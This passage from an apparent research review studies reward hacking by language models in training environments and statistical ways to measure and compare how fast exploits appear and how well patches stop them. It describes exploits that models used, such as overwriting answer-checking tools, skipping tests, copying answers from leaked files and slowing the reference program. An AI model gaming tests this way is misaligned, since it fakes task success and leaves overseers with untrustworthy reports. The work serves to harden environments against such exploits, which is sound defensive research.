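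High scores could also come from quirks in Gemini's scoring instead of loopholes in the rules. To check, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time. This result is somewhat reassuring, but training can reinforce a quirk that the model cannot identify when asked.

### A later first loophole without lower recall

Another experiment multiplied all the penalties in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. In a social media system, for example, the normal penalty for a suspended account is 100 points, and the highest setting raises it to 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed recall. At 20 times the normal penalties, the model still recovered most of the historical loopholes.

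The penalties delayed the first exploit but barely reduced the variety of exploits, so a team that used only one of these measures would overestimate or underestimate their benefit. Both results matter for planning, because developers get more time before the first repair but still have to make almost as many repairs.

This result may be because the reward depends on the rank of a plan's score, so a penalty 20 times as large can affect the reward only by changing the order of the plans. Once the model finds a loophole that avoids the penalised outcome, the size of the penalty no longer matters.

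However, flat recall is weaker evidence about variety than it seems. At the normal penalties, the first successful plan alone matched 44.37% of the amendments on average, nearly three quarters of the final recall of 61.25%. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of ten amendments because it combined several tricks. A run that found its first loophole late could therefore still reach most of the usual recall with one or two broad plans, even if it found fewer separate loopholes.

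The researchers also tried to limit discovery by changing the training. Making the model's sampling less random was most effective, reducing average recall on three systems from 0.70 to 0.57. If each system has ten known amendments, as the figures suggest, the model found about four fewer out of 30. Other settings gave averages between 0.63 and 0.80, so part of the drop could be chance.

### New loopholes or reworded ones

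To see what happens over a longer period, the researchers extended training to 100 steps on five of the real regulations.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Step with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

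In three of the five systems, the model reached its best score within the first 12 steps but kept finding loopholes until the end. For airline tickets, it never beat its first-step score, yet it found a loophole every 1.5 steps on average. Developers who watched only the best score would have thought the search had ended very early.

Many of the later loopholes, such as the reworded ones in the drug patent and credit card systems, were essentially the same as earlier ones. The reward may have encouraged rewording, because any plan that obeyed the patches earned at least 0.5, even if its score was far below the record.

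The earlier rule for novelty judges a patch by its aim, so reworded loopholes count as variants of surviving exploits. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the number of new exploits. For airline tickets, a rough calculation suggests how much lower the true number could be. Between them, the 65 loopholes matched seven of the ten known amendments. In the ten-step runs, 12.8% of plans matched no amendment. If the same share applied here, about eight of the 65 loopholes would match none and the other 57 would fall under the seven amendments, making at most about 15 families. The share could be higher in a long run, because the model may exploit unknown loopholes once patches have closed the known ones.

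There may also have been fewer loopholes left to find. In four of the five systems, the pass rate was zero at the last step. But with only six rollouts per step, that would happen by chance fairly often even if one plan in five could still pass. Each system had only 600 rollouts over the whole 100-step run, fewer than a typical run in Deng and colleagues' experiments had in three steps.

The survival test gives some evidence that the loopholes were not all superficial. Loopholes from training and from evolutionary search needed a similar number of patches each, but those from training survived considerably longer. Many loopholes from evolutionary search seemed independent until a few patches closed them together. However, each round patches the most common loophole left in the pool, so the test favours methods that find unusual loopholes.

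### Patching that appears to converge

Zhong and colleagues got a more encouraging result by alternating three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, and a fixer changes the tests to block whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task honestly to check that the new tests still accept a real solution. Each task goes through up to ten rounds of attack. The hacker has three attempts per round, and if all three fail, the loop stops and the task counts as "robust against the current hacker".

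The researchers used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer, then tested the results with stronger models. The tasks in KernelBench, one of their two collections, involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. The 100 tasks they used share one scoring program, so they tested the repaired version on one task. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 15 published exploits and had it attempt each about nine times. The repair reduced its success rate from 62% to 0% with the descriptions and from 76% to 0% without them.

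On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents work at the command line, the improvement was smaller. Success with known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and success without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The repaired tests also accepted only 65% of honest attempts, down from 76%. Some tasks may be impossible to repair this way. One task is to delete a file securely, but in the test environment secure deletion leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion.

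On KernelBench, the final tests blocked every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver there with a fixed reference solution that did not submit a program in the usual way, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked the usual submission method. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, which raised acceptance of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest work to 98% and still let no attack through.

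The same relaxation had a very different effect at round 5. Before it, only 5% of the known exploits succeeded, but no honest attempts did. After it, 41% of the known exploits succeeded. Much of the apparent security at round 5 therefore came from rejecting almost everything. Developers who track attack success over rounds also need to track how often honest attempts succeed.

The second qualification is that the zero applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Old exploits on KernelBench had stopped working by round 8, but the hacker inside the loop, which could read the scoring program, was still finding new ones when the run ended after 14 rounds. SocioHack shows the same split between old and new exploits.

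#### More rounds and stronger attackers

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) extended the loop to 15 rounds. Before the first round, the researchers moved the tests to a separate container that received only the agent's finished output, so the agent could not tamper with the testing software directly. GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 tested them at several stages. The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

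| Stage | Attack, no hints | Attack, known exploits described | Attack, tests visible | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After isolation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

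Isolation accounts for more than two thirds of the total fall in the success rate of attacks without hints. The first two rounds of patching also helped considerably, but the rate fell by only one percentage point between rounds 5 and 15. Over the same rounds, the success rate for a model that could read the tests fell by almost ten points, though most of its attacks still succeeded. A developer who tested only without hints would have reason to stop at round 5, when many flaws remained.

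A model in training usually cannot read the tests, but it could learn much of what they check from the reward it receives after each of thousands of attempts. Its success rate might therefore fall between those of attackers with and without access to the tests.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds matter. In a comparison condition, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unrepaired task, and the fixer then made a single repair. With the same checks on the repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks when it could read the tests, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. In one task, the hacker disabled a tool that compared answers, the fixer added a replacement, and the hacker then overwrote the replacement. Later attacks made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early. A single collection of attacks would have missed the overwrite because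 the replacement did not exist yet. However, the full loop cost about six times as much, $153 against $25, so some of its advantage may come from the extra effort.

Under the novelty rule, overwriting the replacement tool is a variant of the first attack if the patch was meant to keep submitted work from changing the checker. Skipping tests would be a new exploit. A log of 15 rounds can therefore overstate the variety of exploits, as SocioHack's counts do.

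### What three failed attacks can establish

The stopping rule is weak because it rests on only three attempts. If half of all attacks would still succeed, three independent attempts would all fail one time in eight. Over ten rounds at that success rate, the loop would stop too early about 74% of the time. In practice, later attempts use notes on earlier failures, so the hacker may do somewhat better. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 failures in a row.

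The round at which the loop stops also depends heavily on the hacker. When Zhong and colleagues' hacker could not read the KernelBench scoring program and the tasks did not share patches, the loop classified the tested task as robust at round 2. However, 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with known exploits still worked. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 44% of attacks with hints and 61% without, the same rates as with no patches. When the hacker could read the scoring program but the tasks still did not share patches, the loop continued until round 8, and almost no attacks succeeded. Developers who took an early stop as a sign of a safe environment would therefore prefer the loop that left the tests weakest.

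An uninformed search can easily miss an exploit. One KernelBench exploit makes a program look fast by slowing down the reference program it is compared with. None of 49 uninformed attempts found it, but hackers who could read the scoring program used it twice. With zero successes in 49 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.1%, 49 attempts would miss the exploit 95% of the time, but a training step with 256 rollouts would have about a 23% chance of including it. The model making these attempts had been told to cheat, so the rate at the start of ordinary training could be much lower.

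Zeng and colleagues made the rule stricter. The loop can stop after three failures only if it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version has reached the target reward. Even so, one KernelBench task received the label "robust" after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another exploit that hid the real work from the timer. The researchers describe the label as a result of the search, not a security guarantee.

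In *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers applied a similar rule before a large training run and stopped only when their hack agent could not exploit any environment. They kept auditing rollouts during training, and confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to 500 exploits per step. They also set the reward for confirmed exploits to zero, so the run does not show how far exploits would have spread if the search before training had been the only protection.

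### Why the results differ

The attackers in the hacker-fixer loops are prompted, not trained. They are told to cheat from the first attempt, so they find common exploits quickly, but a success does not change their weights, so rare exploits stay rare. Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop during reinforcement learning to future work. SocioHack gives some idea of how much training the attacker could matter. On real regulations, the model with fixed weights recovered only about 70% as many amendments as the model in training, although patches accumulated for both.

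But training does not always keep producing exploits. Fuchs and colleagues extended one sequence of hockey agents to 30 agents. The first ten all found a usable strategy, but only three of the last eleven did. The rink has limited space and the game has a limited number of shot types, so the agents may have been running out of options. Some of the later agents could also have got stuck, since a second sequence with another seed found a strategy that the first had missed.

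Rules written in ordinary language have no such clear limit. A model can describe the same scheme in countless ways, and each patch in SocioHack adds another sentence that a language model has to interpret. Patches to a scoring program are easier to check because developers can run them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* recommends running each new test on the exploit it should block, instead of trusting a judge's opinion that it will. SocioHack's plans cannot be run this way, which probably helps explain why so many of its patches blocked a phrase but not the scheme behind it.

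Code patches can also create vulnerabilities. Zhong and colleagues ran one version of their loop on Terminal Bench in which tasks shared patches and the hacker could not read the tests. Confirmed success with known exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7%. The researchers suggest the patches had added software that these exploits could use.

Patching is more efficient when tasks share a scoring program. On KernelBench, the final tests for the evaluated task included patches from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself. Eight rounds on this task therefore drew on searches across up to 100 tasks, while each SocioHack patch protected only one system. Zeng and colleagues' results with Opus 5 partly fit this explanation.

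| Collection | Original, no hints | After isolation, no hints | After patching, no hints | After patching, tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 81.1% |
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% | 74.2% |

Attacks without hints almost disappeared on KernelBench but remained common on SETA, whose tasks use many different programs and settings. Most of the drop on KernelBench came from isolation, before the loop had patched anything. When Opus 5 could read the tests, KernelBench was the easiest of the three to exploit. Its shared scoring program therefore seems to have become hard to attack blindly but still to have flaws.

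*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) also shows the importance of isolation. The researchers ran an automated search for exploits in ten benchmarks. After one patch, the original exploits almost always failed, but when the researchers searched again, the share of tasks they could exploit had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. In some of the others, the agent and the scoring program ran in the same process, so each patch left the agent with other ways to interfere. The researchers continued patching only the four better-designed benchmarks, and the share fell to zero in two of them within three rounds. This is good evidence that patching can work in a well-isolated environment, but exploits would be most likely to keep returning in the six benchmarks they left out.

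## Comparing results across environments

To decide which environments to repair or audit first, a team has to compare waiting times, hazards and counts across environments with different tasks, batch sizes and flaws. Even the way time is measured can change which environment looks worse.

### Choosing a clock

Suppose a new exploit takes hold in environment A after 100 steps of 256 rollouts, with 2,000 tokens per rollout. In environment B, it takes hold after 60 steps of 1,024 rollouts, with 500 tokens per rollout. A's model has 4 billion parameters and each step takes 5 minutes, while B's has 8 billion and each step takes 10 minutes.

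| Clock | A | B | Sooner | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 60 | B | Choosing a checkpoint to return to |
| Rollouts | 25,600 | 61,440 | A | Estimating the chance of discovery |
| Tokens | 51.2 million | 30.7 million | B | Budgeting text for one model |
| Compute (tokens × parameters) | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | A | Comparing costs across model sizes |
| Wall time | 8.3 hours | 10 hours | A | Scheduling audits |

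A team that audits once a day needs to compare wall time, and A is slightly worse by that measure. To measure how hard the exploit was to find, a team should count rollouts, because each one is another chance of discovery. Onset also depends on how fast updates spread the exploit, so no single unit is a perfect measure of it. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per task can bring onset at an earlier step, so comparing environments by steps alone tends to make those with large batches look more dangerous.

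Converting between clocks with an average can also give the wrong total. If A's rollouts grow steadily from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens over the 100 steps, the average of 2,000 gives 25.6 million tokens for the first 50 steps, but those steps use 19.2 million. Exploits can change rollout length. In one task from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, solving the problem honestly took about eight tool calls, while o3 copied the answer from a leaked file in two. Developers can avoid these errors by logging the running total on every clock at each step.

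### Ratios within one environment

One way to compare environments is to divide the time to a new exploit after the patch by the time to the first exploit before it. If the first exploit took 50 steps in environment A and 20 in B, and the new one took 100 steps in A and 60 in B, the ratios are 2 and 3. The units cancel, so the ratio is the same whether time is measured in steps, episodes, tokens or hours, as long as batch size, rollout length and speed are the same before and after the patch.

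In Prime Intellect's experiments with the secretly rewarded word "silver", such ratios varied between models. Without any added instruction, the word took over at step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and step 66 in the 3-billion-parameter model. With an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, it took over at steps 41 and 53, giving ratios of 0.64 and 0.80. The instruction therefore sped up the takeover in both models, contrary to what one would expect. Permission to optimise for any scoring pattern had opposite effects in the two models, with ratios of 0.80 and more than 1.5, though these apparently come from single runs.

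The ratio is noisy even with several runs. A patch with no effect would typically seem to change the waiting time by about a quarter, judging by the variation between Deng and colleagues' groups of five runs.

The ratio also depends on how easy the environment was to exploit before the patch. A patch that raises the time to first exploit from 5 steps to 50 has a ratio of 10, while one that raises it from 200 to 400 has a ratio of 2, even though the second environment is much safer. The two times are also usually measured from different starting models, so developers need a comparison arm to interpret the ratio (see "Whether a patch removes the exploit or only suppresses it").

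Ratios of exploit rates have similar problems. The table shows how often three models succeeded in attacking Terminal Bench tasks before and after Zeng and colleagues isolated and repaired the tests.

| Attacker | No hints | Ratio | Tests visible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% to 7.8% | 0.18 | 82.4% to 49.3% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% to 12.1% | 0.17 | 99.3% to 63.1% | 0.64 |
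| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% to 8.2% | 0.35 | 83.3% to 40.2% | 0.48 |

In relative terms, the repairs reduced Gemini's success rate the least without hints but the most when the tests were visible. The tasks and repairs were the same in both cases, so the relative reduction depends on the environment, the model and the information the model has.

### Pooling hazard ratios

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine trials from hospitals with different patients. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 128 articles on how to do this. In the simplest approach, which has two stages, researchers estimate a hazard ratio within each trial, then average the logarithms of the ratios, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

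Suppose a new kind of patch has a hazard ratio of 0.5 in one environment, based on 20 exploits, and 0.8 in another, based on 10. With groups of equal size, the variance of each log ratio is roughly 4 divided by the number of exploits, so the first environment gets twice the weight when the results are pooled. The pooled ratio is 0.58, with a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 1.20, so 30 exploits are too few to rule out that the patch has no effect.

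Researchers can also fit one model to all the runs. One option is the stratified Cox model, with a separate baseline hazard for each environment j:

hⱼ(t | x) = h₀ⱼ(t) × e^(βx)

A shared-frailty model instead gives all environments the same baseline curve and multiplies it by a factor zⱼ, the environment's frailty:

hⱼ(t | x) = zⱼ × h₀(t) × e^(βx)

In the model, the frailties follow a distribution with a mean of 1, so an environment with a frailty of 2 has twice the average hazard at every step.

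The stratified model largely avoids the problem of choosing a clock because it uses only the order in which runs exploit within each environment. Researchers could count steps in A and tokens in B and get the same β as with a single clock, provided that all runs in an environment convert between clocks in the same way. That condition fails if batch size varies between runs, because one run can then be first in steps and another first in rollouts.

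The shared-frailty model assumes that all environments share a time scale and that their hazards have the same shape. It would fit poorly if exploits appeared at a steady rate in one environment and only after step 140 in another. But it can use comparisons between environments, which helps when each has only a few runs. An environment with a single run adds nothing to a stratified estimate. De Jong and colleagues prefer stratification in general, and it is probably the better default here too, since hazards in training can differ so much in shape.

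They also recommend letting the effect vary between trials. Suppose the typical hazard ratio is 0.5. If the standard deviation of the log ratios is 0.2, the patch's hazard ratio is between 0.34 and 0.74 in about 95% of environments. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the range is 0.10 to 2.4, and the patch makes exploits more frequent in some environments. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers should report the range with it.

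#### The effect of a longer watch

Hazard ratios also depend on how long researchers observe the runs. Suppose again that half of all runs are vulnerable, with a hazard of 10 per 1,000 steps, and that a patch halves this to 5. Among all runs still at risk, the hazard ratio between patched and unpatched runs is 0.5 at the start, 0.70 at step 100 and 1.13 at step 200. The ratio rises because vulnerable runs drop out of the unpatched group faster, even though the patch halves their hazard throughout.

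A team that watched for 100 steps would therefore get a better ratio than one that watched for 400, even with the same patch and kind of runs. Adjusting for features that make a run vulnerable reduces this problem, as de Jong and colleagues explain, but developers have to know and record those features.

### Average time free of exploits

Restricted mean survival time is an alternative that does not assume a constant hazard ratio. Royston and Parmar (2013) propose it for clinical trials in *Restricted mean survival time*. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen horizon. For the ten invented runs, it was about 213 steps with a horizon of 400.

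Fuzz testing offers a precedent. *Magma* (2020) introduced a collection of programs with known bugs, ran each fuzzer ten times on each program, and used Kaplan-Meier curves to include trials that never found a given bug. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) uses the restricted mean for the same purpose, with a 72-hour horizon and an uncertainty interval for each bug. Its results table marks bugs that a fuzzer never found with a separate symbol, so readers can't mistake them for bugs found at the end of a trial.

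A fair comparison of two environments uses the same horizon for both. The restricted mean for the ten runs is 139 steps with a horizon of 200 steps, which is 70% of the horizon, but only 53% of the horizon when it is 400 steps, so dividing by the horizon does not make results with different horizons comparable. If developers watched one environment for only 200 steps, they have to cut the other off at 200 as well. They also have to choose whether to measure the horizon in steps or rollouts, since 60 steps contain 15,360 rollouts in A and 61,440 in B.

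The restricted mean has another limit when researchers use it to compare patches. *Bias and precision of methods for estimating the difference in restricted mean* points out that the difference between two groups depends on the baseline hazard as well as the treatment effect. Over a horizon of 400 steps, halving a constant hazard of 10 per 1,000 steps adds about 75 exploit-free steps. Halving a hazard of 1 per 1,000 adds only 33, because most runs would have had no exploit even without the patch. Developers often want the absolute gain for planning, but it is a poor way to compare the quality of patches made in different environments.

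### Comparing diversity

The number of exploit families found rises with the number of exploits found, so developers need to standardize the samples before comparing environments. Ecologists do this by rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller sample would have contained. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) describes two versions. Size-based rarefaction reduces all samples to the same number of individuals, while coverage-based rarefaction reduces them to the same Good-Turing coverage.

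The ten invented runs produced six first exploits, with three from family A, two from B and one from C. Suppose a second environment produced twelve first exploits, with nine from one family and one from each of three others. If developers draw six of the twelve at random, the common family will always appear and each rare one has a 50% chance of appearing, so the expected number of families is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

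For the coverage-based comparison, the second environment has a coverage of 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. The first has 0.83, so its sample has to shrink to just under four exploits, where its expected coverage is also 0.75.

| Comparison | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Families seen | 3 | 4 |
| Expected families among six exploits | 3 | 2.5 |
| Expected families at 75% coverage | 2.6 | 4 |

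The first environment looks more varied at equal size, but the second looks more varied at equal coverage. Shimadzu shows that the two methods can disagree like this because they measure different aspects of a community. Equal size suits developers who expect to deal with the next six exploits, while equal coverage suits those who want to know how many repairs would cover three quarters of all exploits. Böhme recommends coverage for judging how complete a testing campaign is, because it does not require an estimate of the total number of species.

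Two samples with the same number of exploits may have taken different amounts of effort to collect. If six exploits took ten runs to find in one environment and a hundred in another, the second environment is much safer. Developers should therefore also compare the number of exploit families found in equal numbers of runs, with the same number of rollouts and the same search method.

The exploit rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Each model in the Terminal Bench test had three tries per task. Without hints, Opus 5 beat the repaired tests on 12.1% of tries and at least once on 17.6% of tasks.

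### What rescaling cannot remove

Environments still differ after all these adjustments, first in how many flaws they have. In an audit of 1,860 tasks, Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 22% of all tasks but in 53% of those in Terminal Bench 2.0. The 22% figure depends on what counts as a task. Zhong and colleagues put it at 16% with the same number of exploiting attempts, probably because the two teams counted duplicates differently. Such a difference in counting would affect any comparison based on the share of flawed environments.

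Environments also differ in how hard the honest reward is to earn. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which encouraged the exploit even though it should have made "silver" less attractive. The rule excluded so many ordinary words that the model could no longer improve much at the honest task, so the secret reward became the easier way to gain. A patch can block or penalise a known exploit and still make another appear sooner by making the honest task harder. A ratio of times to first exploit before and after such a patch would combine both effects.

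#### How much exploit rates vary

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models attempted tasks from four families, in which they cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs or reconstructed damaged files. The table shows the percentage of attempts with an exploit for five of the models.

| Model | Data | Logs | Speed | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 12.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 13.5 |
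| o3 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.2 |
| o1 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Apart from ties, all 13 models rank in the same order in every family. The ratios between their rates are less stable. For example, o3's rate is 94% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on logs but only 62% on data. The order among the models with the lowest rates is also less reliable. Each family had ten instances of six steps, so one exploit would be well over 1% of the attempts, and rates such as 0.3% can't be simple shares of that many attempts.

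Each task also had a harder version with the same available exploits but more data, tighter limits and more checks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the larger increase in percentage points (8.4 against 3.3) but the smaller one as a ratio (1.6 times against 6.5), so which model seems more sensitive to difficulty depends on the scale used.

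#### Checking the hardening result

The same paper reports that four protective measures together reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). It describes these figures as averages over all models and tasks. The average success rate matches that description, but the plain average of the 13 overall exploit rates is 4.6%. The reported 6.5% may be higher because the comparison included more of the harder tasks or longer chains of tasks, both of which had higher exploit rates. Starting from 4.6%, the reduction would still be 83%, close to the reported 88%, so the discrepancy does not change the main conclusion.

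The separate effects of the measures are also informative.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Protected scoring program | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four individual reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 available, so some measures must have stopped the same exploits. If each measure removed its share independently of the others, 1.3% would remain; the reported figure is somewhat lower, at 0.8%.

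The larger uncertainty is in detection. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 attempts flagged by the automatic rules and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged attempts. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged attempts could still contain an exploit. If that were true both before and after the protective measures, the real rates would be about 11.5% and 6.5%, a reduction of less than half. This is the pessimistic extreme, but it shows how much missed exploits can affect a comparison of low rates.

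The models also received no further training in the protected environment, so the result is good evidence that simple measures stop the exploits these models already use, but not that new exploits would take longer to appear in training.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting flaws, because they then know how many there are and can detect exploits exactly. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. This is good evidence that the models differed in inclination and not in ability, because both faced the same known set of flaws.

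Exploit detection can fail even when the flaws are planted. In EleutherAI's earlier training runs, many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed tests happened to miss.

Planted flaws may also be much easier to find than natural ones. For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs for more than 80 years of processor time. In the network program tcpdump, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs but none of 28 known natural ones, and across all the programs they found none of 50 natural bugs. The researchers suggest that planted bugs tend to lie close to the code a program runs most often. An answer file that researchers leave in a model's workspace may be similarly easy to find.

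A compromise is to restore real flaws that were previously fixed. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this by undoing old repairs in current versions of real programs. Code added with each bug records whether a fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the fault. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers reached 77 of 127 bugs and triggered 43. Developers could likewise undo old patches in copies of their environments, then record how many flaws the model comes across and how many it exploits for reward. Such a set needs upkeep, since changes to the programs had made 57 of the 138 bugs in an earlier version of Magma unusable. It also contains only flaws that somebody has already found, which may be easier to find than the rest.

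### Whether to report only rankings

One could argue, with good evidence, that a common scale is a mistake and that developers should rank recipes or patches only within an environment. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the order of the models carried over between task families better than the ratios did. Changing only the scoring of the honest task could double the time until "silver" took over, so a difference in that time between two environments may have little to do with the exploit.

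Model rankings don't always carry over across environments either. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on games with several kinds of planted flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest exploit rate for bugs in the game's code, at 8%, but the highest for tampering with an opponent's instructions, at 31.4%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between exploiting code bugs and opening a hidden solution file was about 0.08. Some of this is noise, since each rate for code bugs rests on about 25 sequences of games. Still, no other model tampered with instructions in more than 5.7% of sequences, so noise is unlikely to explain Gemini's reversal. Rankings probably agreed better in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* because its task families shared similar workspaces and scoring.

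A ranking also requires a common measure of training time if the recipes use different batch sizes. Developers can learn from it that one recipe is safer than another, but not whether to audit every hour or every week. A team with limited staff has to choose between environments, so it will compare them informally if it has no measurements.

The most defensible approach is to publish absolute times for each environment, with their clock and horizon, and to compare patches or recipes using hazard ratios within each environment. A single ranking of environments would combine too many differences to be useful.

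To test how far a common scale works, researchers could try the same six patches or recipes in ten environments, estimate the hazard ratios in nine and predict those in the tenth, repeating this until each environment had been left out once. If the predicted ratios were usually close to the measured ones, a common scale for effects would be justified. If only their order were right, rankings would be the better summary, and if neither were right, developers would have to test each environment separately. With ten runs of each combination, this would take 600 runs, or about $384 at the $0.64 that Prime Intellect paid for a small experiment. Ten runs would give only rough estimates for each combination, but the cost is low enough to repeat the study with more. Larger models might behave differently.

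### What to report

Other researchers can make most of these comparisons if developers publish a few details with each result. The table gives an example using the ten invented runs, with other details made up where needed.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event definition | First step at which a new exploit makes up half of all rollouts |
| Clock | Steps since the patch, with running totals of rollouts, tokens, compute and hours |
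| Horizon | 400 steps |
| Number of runs | 10, all from the same checkpoint |
| Censored runs | 3 at step 400, and 1 at step 100 after a machine failure |
| Search effort | 256 rollouts per step, with no prompt to look for exploits |
| Grouping rule | Same family if each exploit's patch also stops the other |
| Detector error | Misses 10% of known exploits and flags 2% of honest rollouts |
| Comparison arm | 10 runs restarted from the untrained model with the same patch |
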